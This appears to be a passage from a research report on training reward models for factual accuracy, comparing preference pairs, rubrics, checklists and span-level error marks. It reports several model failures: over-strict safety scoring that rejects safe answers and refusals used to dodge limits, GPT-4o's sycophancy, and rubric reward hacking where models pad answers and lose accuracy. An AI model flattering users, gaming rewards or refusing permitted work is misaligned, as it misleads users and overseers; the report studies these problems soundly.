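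This calculation counts each label once per answer. In Dai and colleagues' formula, each pair has its own two label terms, so an answer's label counts as often as its comparisons do. The second answer's cost then settles at half of −0.9, or −0.45, however many comparisons there are. If the cost model could set every answer's cost independently, comparisons among safe answers would never push one of them over the boundary. A real cost model scores new answers by features they share with others, so it can still put some on the wrong side, but the example doesn't prove that it must.

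Pandit and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the published cost model is too strict. They used it to score 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model, and it rated only 94 as safe. Their replacement rated 786 of the same answers safe, and human experts agreed about 714 of those, so the older model must have rejected at least 620 answers the experts considered safe. One rejected answer, to a novelist asking about a jailbreak scene, advised calling a locksmith. The researchers attribute such mistakes largely to alarming words, which is a separate problem from ranking harmless answers.

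Pandit and colleagues instead use a classifier trained without comparisons, on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. It outputs the probability that an answer is unsafe, so two harmless answers can now both score close to zero. However, the labels no longer distinguish a mildly harmful answer from a very harmful one, which Pandit and colleagues list as a limitation.

People judged the language model trained with this classifier less harmful than the original in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. The team had also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

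### From harmful to false

The same formula would work for factual errors if $s$ were +1 for an answer with a false claim and −1 for one without. Both penicillin answers would then get +1, and training would raise the cost of both. The label terms would therefore also work on pairs where both answers are false, where the extra margin that Chaduvula and colleagues used had no effect. But Dai and colleagues tested their method on harm, as did Pandit and colleagues, and there are reasons to expect factual correctness to be harder.

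Raters can often recognise a harmful answer by reading it, but a false date looks much like a true one. If two answers share an error and a rater misses it, the rater will pass both, and training will then lower the cost assigned to the false claim. A plain comparison would have left that cost unchanged. With the label terms alone, an error that 60% of raters notice would get a cost of 0.41, which is on the correct side of the boundary. An error that only 20% notice would get −1.39, so the model would learn to score it as true. A pass should therefore mean that someone checked the facts, and raters need a separate button for "I don't know".

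The line between passing and failing is harder to draw for long answers. If an answer contains 30 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being true, about 55% of such answers will contain no error. Under a strict standard, the other 45% would fail, whether the mistake was a misspelled name or a fatal dose. Raters could fail only answers with serious errors, but then the label would not record minor ones. Keeping the comparison term helps because it can still rank two answers that both fail.

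Limiting harmful or false content can also encourage evasion. A refusal is usually safe, and a vague answer usually contains few false claims, so the model could stay within the limit by saying very little. Dai and colleagues counter this by also rewarding helpfulness. A version for factual accuracy would need a helpfulness judgment that rewards specific, correct information.

### Thumbs-up votes and pleasing answers

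A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also an absolute label, but users usually base it on whether they liked the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that the combined changes in the update had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

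This early assessment doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the votes, since the update also changed other things, including the use of memory and newer data. It also doesn't show that comparisons would have been safer. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, in tests that draw on side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs votes and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

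A user who wrongly believes that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938 may give a thumbs-up to two answers that say so and a thumbs-down to one that gives the correct year. A reward model trained on these absolute ratings would learn to reward the user's mistake.

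## Separate ratings for accuracy and other attributes

An overall score, like an overall comparison, mixes an answer's accuracy with its style, so good style can make up for a false claim. Suppose Answer B, which gives the wrong city as well as the wrong year, were the better organised of the two penicillin answers. A careful rater might then enter these invented scores, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Answer | Accuracy | Organisation | Average |
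|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong year) | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B (wrong year and city) | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |

If the rater's overall impression is a weighted average, with weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on organisation, A's lead over B is

$$w(3-2) + (1-w)(4-6) = 3w - 2$$

Suppose answer B wrongly puts Fleming's laboratory in Oxford, but its lead over answer A in organisation is twice A's lead in accuracy. A rater who combines the two attributes into one preference will choose A only if accuracy gets more than two-thirds of the weight. With equal weights the rater chooses B, which trains the reward model to prefer the answer with the error. A separate accuracy rating favours A however the rater judges the organisation.

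### Comparing accuracy and rating it

Asking about accuracy separately doesn't by itself record an error that both answers share. Suppose both answers give the wrong year, and B also gives the wrong city. Asked "Which answer is more accurate?", raters choose A, just as they would if both years were right. Asked "How accurate is this answer?" about each one, they might give A a 3 and B a 2, instead of the 7 and 6 they would have given if the years were right. The shared error then lowers both ratings.

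Many recent systems that judge answers by written criteria still compare answers with each other instead of rating each one separately. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers in pairs using criteria that adapt to the answers. The judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reads a list of criteria and two answers, then outputs which answer it prefers. Using criteria this way can keep style from outweighing accuracy, but if both answers fail the same criterion, the final preference doesn't show it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a yes or no for each criterion is enough to work out which answer is better, but the preference alone isn't enough to recover the result for each criterion.

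Recording more attributes doesn't always make a reward model better at ranking answers. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on all five ratings, and it did slightly worse on RewardBench than the one they trained on helpfulness alone.

### How much a factual error lowers an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how far overall scores reflect particular kinds of error. They used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four language models, plus the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowd workers marked each text yes or no for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance, factual error and inconsistency with the request. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Both groups saw two texts at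 a time and judged each one separately.

The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{overall score} \approx b_0 - \sum_k b_k e_k$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the first group marked error $k$ and 0 if it didn't, and $b_k$ is the number of points that the error takes off the overall score. They used a version called Lasso, which sets weak effects to exactly zero. Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. The four kinds with no effect were also the rarest, so the data say little about them.

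Factual errors may have had little effect on overall scores because raters noticed false claims and forgave them, or because they never noticed them. The second explanation is plausible in many cases because Hosking and colleagues asked the error group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but asked the group giving overall scores only how happy they would be with each text as a user. A separate accuracy rating would record the errors that raters forgave, but not necessarily the ones they missed.

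Unreliable labels may also have made the effect look smaller than it is, because a regression on noisy labels tends to underestimate their effect. Annotators agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94).

The error group also gave overall scores after marking the errors. Those scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the other group's scores did. Some of this is probably people being consistent with what they had just entered, but it suggests that asking about specific errors first can lead people to take them into account in their overall scores.

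### Confident wording and the halo effect

A separate accuracy rating is useful only if raters base it on accuracy. To test this, Hosking and colleagues collected another 1,500 texts from models given hidden instructions about style, such as to write authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each kind of error. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

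| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. Training on the workers' accuracy labels would therefore have rewarded confident wording and possibly false claims.

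The researchers' figures are only estimates. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, and each of the five styles had only about 60 of the 300 texts. Chance could explain much of the difference in error rates between the styles, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% on the assertive texts.

Psychologists call this kind of influence a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of something affects their ratings of its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike documented it in 1920. Hosking and colleagues found another sign of it when they showed raters texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make a text's facts less accurate, but the raters marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these texts, even though the instructions asked them to judge each quality separately.

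The models in that study date from 2023, and there seems to be no direct replication with current models or a large group of expert raters. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a newer paper on a related question, describes tests in which researchers changed the length or emotional tone of an answer, or left its text alone and added a marker such as an appeal to authority. People's ratings of separate qualities, including factual consistency, moved by less than 0.30 points on average. LLM judges' scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points when the markers appeared. People can therefore ignore some superficial changes, but these tests didn't vary how confident the answers sounded, and a stable rating doesn't show that the rater found the errors.

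LLM judges show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 LLM judges with human raters on scoring student essays for several traits. It measures halo as the correlation that remains between trait scores after adjusting for essays that really are better all round. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, the median judge had a halo of 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. LLM judges may separate qualities somewhat better than people do, at least when scoring essays, where the traits don't require checking facts.

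One partial remedy is to show raters two answers that sound equally assertive, as *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests. This would stop an answer from winning on its tone, but if both answers sound confident, raters may miss false claims in both. Another is to ask about one quality at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does by giving LLM judges a single criterion per request.

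### Rubrics and checklists

A rater who has to score accuracy from 1 to 7 still has to find the errors. A rubric, or checklist, narrows the task to yes-or-no questions that someone has written for one particular prompt. For the history of penicillin, three of them might be:

- Does the answer say that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928?
- Does it place the discovery at St Mary's Hospital in London?
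- Does it explain what Florey and Chain contributed?

Both answers fail the question about the year, and only B fails the one about the hospital. The rater doesn't need to know when Fleming made his discovery, because the question provides the date. A good rubric is therefore the first format in this report that can catch an error the rater would otherwise have missed. Whoever writes the question must still know the answer, and developers often have a language model write the rubrics. If the model makes the same error, the rubric will give the year as 1938.

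*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests checklists as a source of training data. For each of 130,000 user instructions, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scored two new answers on every item, and small programs helped check requirements such as word count. The answer with the higher weighted average was labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

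The researchers repeated the training with other sources of labels, including Skywork, a reward model trained on preference pairs. InFoBench measures how many of a user's detailed requirements an answer meets. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on general chat prompts.

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
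| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| LLM judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| LLM judge, average of four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| LLM judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The bottom three rows use the same judge, and the results improve as its questions become more specific. Separate ratings of four fixed qualities, including truthfulness, beat a single score, and checklists beat both.

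Checklists did better than the pairwise reward model at detailed instructions and worse at general chat. On FollowBench, another test of detailed instructions, the checklist raised the share of answers that met every requirement from 71.4% to 75.3%, while Skywork lowered it to 69.5%. But Skywork was better at picking the preferred answer in RewardBench's difficult chat tasks (89.9% against 80.7%). The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. None of these benchmarks measures factual accuracy separately, and many checklist items concern whether the answer did what the user asked.

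The procedure also discards some of the checklist results. It turns the scores back into pairs and keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on some item. If both penicillin answers fail the item about the year, the labels "chosen" and "rejected" don't show that both failed.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can lower an answer's score only for faults it covers. If the penicillin rubric had no question about the hospital, Answer B would lose no points for saying "Oxford". Worse, a model can gain points by adding material listed in the rubric, and each added sentence is another chance to make a mistake.

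Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with a strong LLM judge checking each answer against a rubric. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

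The decline is probably due to what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used an LLM to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a topic, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that penalized something undesirable. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it might be wrong. Their evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, with LLMs as the judges, so it doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the decline. It is still a good reason not to treat a high rubric score as a sign of accuracy.

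A criterion that covers an error can still fail to catch it if the judge applies it loosely. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly awarded passes early on and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrong passes came from criteria that required two things when the answer had only one. For example, a judge might pass "names Fleming and dates the discovery to 1928" when the answer names Fleming but omits the date. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances although the required content is missing.

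Developers can update the rubric as new faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. On three benchmarks, this improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Comparisons can therefore help produce absolute criteria, but if both answers say 1938, comparing them is unlikely to suggest a criterion about the year. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

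### Combining the ratings into one reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number for each answer, so developers have to combine the separate ratings again. The standard method for a rubric is a weighted average,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a penicillin rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. An answer with the wrong year that meets the other nine gets 0.9. One that gives the right year but leaves out two minor points gets 0.8, so the false answer wins even though the rubric caught its error. Tripling the weight on the year reverses the result, to 0.75 against 0.83. But if the rubric had more minor points, the false answer could make up the difference again.

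*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how damaging this can be. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the criteria, and then gave it two scores. "Coverage" measures how well it meets detailed, prompt-specific criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" measures how well it meets doctor-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers also repeated the training with other ways of combining the criteria.

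| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One judgment of the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a model was trained on a weighted sum of scores, its coverage rose but its appropriateness fell by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

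The incentive was visible before any training. Editing answers to name a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model that has difficulty with the key decision can therefore gain more reward by adding easy mentions of relevant items than by getting the decision right.

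Changing the weights did not help, at least with the weights tested. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so extras can't compensate for a missing essential in the same group. Asking the judge for one score after it had read the whole checklist did about as well, so the judge can benefit from the checklist without scoring each criterion separately.

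Most of the loss remained in both cases, so Mahmoud and colleagues may be right that it occurs because rubrics omit important faults. Appropriateness fell less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and it rose in writing. An LLM scored both measures, but two LLM judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

All-or-nothing groups also have a drawback. If one group contains all the facts about penicillin, Answers A and B both get zero for it, and B's extra error no longer counts. When the researchers put every criterion into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers received identical rewards, which left the model nothing to learn from in those sets. Developers could instead keep accuracy out of the sum and set a limit on inaccuracy, as Dai and colleagues did for harm, so that good organisation can't make up for false claims.

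Some methods adjust the weights during training. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes one that bases the adjustment on how much the model's current answers differ on each criterion. A criterion that every answer fails, such as giving the right year when they all give 1938, would presumably get little weight. The failure would then barely show in the single reward, and developers could find it only if they had saved the separate ratings.

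## Marking the faulty passage and rewarding at that level

A rubric covers only the faults someone thought of in advance. With span-level feedback, the rater instead marks whatever is wrong in the answer, usually with an error type and a severity.

### From marks to a score

Much of the experience with such marks comes from translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used MQM to compare ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, and later studies have reused their scoring scheme. Professional translators highlighted each error in a segment and gave it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. They also graded it as major (a real translation or grammar error), minor (a small imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste). Translators don't give a score themselves, as *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) points out. A formula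 works it out from their marks:

$$\text{penalty} = 5N_{\text{major}} + N_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,N_{\text{punctuation}}$$

Each $N$ is a number of errors, with minor punctuation errors counted separately from other minor errors. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors gets a penalty of 25. Translators mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, so 25 is also the highest possible penalty. The final score is the average over the translators who marked the segment.

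If each penicillin answer is one segment and every factual error in it counts as major, A gets a penalty of 5 and B gets 10. If both gave the right year, they would get 0 and 5. The gap is the same in both cases, as it was with absolute scores, but the marks also show why each answer lost points.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The weight doesn't measure harm. Developers who care most about accuracy could raise the weight on accuracy errors and recalculate every score from the stored marks, which they couldn't do with an overall score of 4 out of 7. *MQM-APE* (2024) uses a version with a "critical" level worth 25 points and a maximum penalty of 25. If raters called every penicillin error critical, A and B would both reach the maximum, and B's extra error would no longer count.

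Marking errors doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, crowd workers who scored Chinese–English translations from 0 to 6 ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. Two separate groups of professional translators, one marking errors and the other only giving scores from 0 to 6, both ranked the two human translations above every machine translation. Expertise therefore probably explains more of this result than marking does.

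### One reward for each kind of error

Marks can also determine where a reward goes in training. Wu, Hu and colleagues built a complete method around this idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They used T5-large, a small language model even then, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later work builds on their design.

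Each question came with Wikipedia passages for checking the answer. After training the model on 1,000 human-written answers, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Crowd workers marked the errors in one model answer to each of about 2,850 further questions. The categories were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support; and missing information.
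2. The researchers divided the answers into segments whose length depended on the category. They used parts of sentences, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance, whole sentences for factual errors, and the whole answer for missing information.
3. They trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance and factuality models gave a segment +1 if they predicted no error and −1 if they predicted one. The completeness model gave the whole answer a single number.
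4. The language model wrote new answers, and each reward model scored its own segments.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm used these rewards to adjust the language model.

Missing information leaves no words to mark in the answer, so the completeness model learned from pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Its labels showed only which answer left out less and didn't record facts missing from both.

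The reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ denotes an error category and $j$ a segment. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if token $t$ is the last in the segment, at position $T_j^k$, and 0 otherwise. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward model's score for segment $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the category's weight: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares the current model's probability $P$ of writing token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$ with the starting model's probability $P_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

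Answer B might consist of three sentences. The first wrongly dates the discovery to 1938, the second wrongly places it in Oxford, and the third correctly says that Florey and Chain developed the drug. A perfect factuality model would add −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 at the three full stops. Answer A, with the same wrong year but the right city, would get −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. The sentence with the wrong year loses points in both answers. An ordinary reward model would give each answer one number after its last word, so the training algorithm would have to infer which sentence was responsible.

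That algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It uses another network, the value model, to predict at each point how much reward is still to come. PPO makes the preceding tokens more likely if the rewards are higher than predicted, and less likely if they are lower. It also limits how much each update can change the model. A reward has less effect on tokens further back. In the settings Wu and colleagues used, the effect shrinks by at least 5% per token, so a penalty at a full stop has at most 36% of its full effect 20 tokens earlier. But if every sample gives 1938, the value model learns to predict the penalty, and this cancels the penalty's effect just as subtracting the group's average does.

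For comparison, the same workers judged pairs of answers, considering all the errors they could find. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these preferences. The table shows how the three separate reward models rated the answers after each kind of training.

| Training | Parts of sentences rated relevant | Sentences rated factually correct | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
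| Pairwise preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Rewards for separate errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The estimated share of sentences with a factual error was 18.4% after fine-grained training and 21.9% after training on preferences. These estimates are biased toward the fine-grained method, because it trained the language model to score well on the same reward models that produced them. They are also imprecise. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but 68% of its training sentences had no error, so a model that always predicted "no error" might have done nearly as well.

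Human judgments are better evidence. Workers who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors in answers from the model given fine-grained training than in those from the model given preference training. They rated the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

When workers compared the overall quality of the two models' answers, they preferred the fine-grained model's in 61 comparisons (30.5%) and the other model's in 49 (24.5%), and rated the remaining 45% as ties. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The method seems to have reduced particular kinds of error without clearly making people like the answers more.

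### How small should the rewarded unit be?

The comparison between preferences and separate rewards varied both the human judgments and the placement of the rewards. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of placement in another experiment, on toxic language. They used an automatic toxicity scorer to train GPT-2, an early language model, in two ways. One gave a single reward for the whole text, and the other gave a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity score. They then sampled four texts per prompt and averaged the score of the most toxic one, on a scale of 0 to 1. This average was 0.192 for the starting model, 0.130 after training with a single reward and 0.081 after training with a reward per sentence. Both methods used the same scorer, so the improvement from 0.130 to 0.081 came from placing the rewards closer to the problem. The result may not carry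 over to subtle factual errors, because false dates are harder to recognise than toxic words.

In *FoRAG*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on factual accuracy. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama model used web pages to answer questions, and automatic evaluators checked the answers against those pages. They scored factuality once per answer in one version and once per sentence in another. In the most detailed version, they split each sentence into separate claims, scored the claims and combined the results into one reward per sentence.

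| Unit checked for accuracy | Consistent answers, English | Consistent answers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 79.8% | 65.8% |
| Whole answer | 84.9% | 75.6% |
| Sentence | 87.9% | 80.7% |
| Claim within a sentence | 89.0% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement over whole-answer rewards came from scoring each sentence. Going from sentences to claims added only three consistent answers out of 272 in English and six out of 398 in Chinese. The version with claims also needed about 68% more training time than ordinary RLHF. Predicting a reward for every token worked worse than predicting one per sentence, which Cai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. GPT-4 judged the answers. On a sample of Chinese answers, it agreed with people about the accuracy of the whole answer 77.0% of the time, while two rounds of human judgments agreed with each other only 69.5% of the time.

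A more recent method checks small units but gives only one reward for the whole output. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and has an LLM check whether the evidence supports each one. The reward is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the sentences of reasoning and $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards a correct final answer. This lets training distinguish two wrong answers with different amounts of sound reasoning. But the average doesn't preserve which sentence was wrong, so one false sentence lowers the reward for the whole text.

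### Corrections as training pairs

Marks can also guide corrections. Correcting the year in Answer A gives Answer C from the earlier example. Training can then use C as "chosen" and A as "rejected", so that the error both original answers shared appears only in the rejected one.

Everything else in the two texts is identical. When A was paired with B, the subtraction in the Bradley-Terry formula cancelled the wrong year. Now it cancels the organisation, tone and length, so good style can't compensate for the false date.

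CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested a method that produces such pairs from marked passages. Annotators read answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written from a source document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong". They marked an average of 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, using the document and the annotator's reasons. Each version formed a training pair with the one before it. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 pairs.

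The researchers compared this with several other ways of using the data. Four people judged the resulting models in 263 comparisons, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
| Final revisions, as examples to imitate | 1377 |
| Pairs of original answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first revision | 1525 |
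| Original answer and its final revision | 1612 |
| Successive revisions, 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Successive revisions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The best model leads the one trained on ranked pairs by 169 points, so we would expect people to prefer it about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The last three rows are too close to distinguish, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing an answer with a thorough revision of itself, not from training on every step in between.

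The test used only 40 prompts, and people judged overall quality. The result therefore supports training on revisions in general but doesn't show that the model made fewer subtle factual errors. Reducing such errors would also depend on the rewriting model finding the right fact. If an annotator marked the year 1938 as "factually wrong" and the source document didn't give the correct year, the rewriting model might well replace it with another wrong one.

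Direct preference optimization also sometimes failed badly when training on successive revisions, because the texts were nearly identical. The method rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and this gap can widen even while both probabilities fall. CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant designed for similar pairs. They also warn that an intermediate revision might be inconsistent and therefore worse than the original. For example, if a revision corrects the year of a discovery to 1928 but a later sentence still says that war broke out a year after the discovery, the text contradicts itself until a further revision corrects that sentence too.

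### Written feedback and human edits

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another Nvidia project, used corrections written by people. Annotators described each answer's strengths and faults in 50 to 250 words. Other annotators then edited the answer using up to three of these descriptions. An annotator can specify a fault in writing, for instance by saying that the year of discovery should be 1928, without having to mark where the faulty passage begins and ends.

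Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers had those answers edited again and trained a reward model to prefer the good edit to the bad one. They also paired good edits with unedited originals to discourage copying. A model that had learned to edit only by imitation returned the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback clearly described a fault. Human edits keep most of the original words, so copying everything predicts most of the text correctly. After reinforcement learning with the new reward model, the copying stopped.

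Nvidia used the feedback and editing models to improve answers before showing them to a user. In a small human evaluation, annotators preferred the improved answer on 16 prompts and the original on seven, and rated them about the same on 21. They often mentioned better factual accuracy as a reason. The sample is too small to rule out chance, and the evaluation tested the whole system, which also wrote several drafts and chose among them.

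In a separate test without reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues removed the feedback and trained the model only to edit. Its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 86.4 to 84.5, below the original answers' 85.0, while its score on AlpacaEval's easier prompts rose from 64.4 to 67.4. Specific criticism may therefore matter more for difficult questions, although the difference on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error.

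The team didn't ask people to edit answers that most annotators considered not helpful at all, because these needed rewriting from scratch.

### Disagreement over boundaries and severity

Two raters can notice the same mistake but mark different words, with one highlighting "1938" and the other the whole sentence. In Wu and colleagues' data, exact agreement on boundaries was low, but two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, and on whether the answer was complete 85% of the time. These percentages include agreement by chance. The researchers chose the segment lengths for their rewards partly because of these results, which is sensible when the exact boundary doesn't matter.

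Larger segments don't help if annotators mark different faults. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark and why, but moderate agreement (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on which answer was better. They point out that annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so one might well have accepted another's marks.

An unmarked sentence may therefore still contain an error. This matters if developers treat every unmarked sentence as correct, as Wu and colleagues did when they trained their factuality model on sentences checked for errors. If workers miss "1938", the reward model learns to give that sentence +1. Revising only the marked passages is safer in this respect, because the unmarked error appears in both versions and does not directly affect the pair's label.

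*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which it describes as significantly better than agreement under overall scoring methods. Marking errors can therefore be less subjective than giving an overall score, even when raters often disagree.

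Severity is also partly a matter of judgment. Freitag and colleagues gave the six raters in each language pair similar mixes of work, so the raters' average penalties should have been close. Instead, they ranged from about 15% below the mean to 23% above it for English–German, and from 29% below to 26% above for Chinese–English. Some of this variation could come from missed errors as well as different standards. Raters also used the categories differently. One English–German rater recorded fewer accuracy errors but more awkward style, while another hardly used the style category.

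The annotation guidelines in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or reduces its usability. The researchers left out a more serious "critical" level because they expected raters to disagree about where it began, so a mistranslated adjective and a fatal dosage error can both count as major. A translator can compare the meaning with the source, but the severity of a chatbot's error depends on what the user does with the answer. The wrong year for a discovery might matter little to a casual reader but a great deal to someone writing a textbook.

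Averaging several raters' penalties reduces the effect of one strict or lenient person. Freitag and colleagues also recommend having the same people rate the same passages from every system, so that each rater's standards affect all systems equally.

### Faults with no single location

If a history of penicillin never mentions Florey and Chain, the rater can't highlight the omission in the answer. Translators can mark missing content in the source text instead, as the guidelines in *IndicMT Eval* (2022) allow. *Error Span Annotation* treats missing content as a separate type of error and shows that it matters to raters. The number of such errors correlated at −0.45 with the overall score, compared with −0.52 for major errors and −0.20 for minor ones.

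Wu and colleagues had Wikipedia passages to check answers against, so they could ask workers to mark the sentences that an answer should have used. Workers found missing information in 75% of the answers, so leaving out that category would have hidden a very common fault. An open question has no source text that determines what the answer must include, but a rubric can list the facts that a good answer needs.

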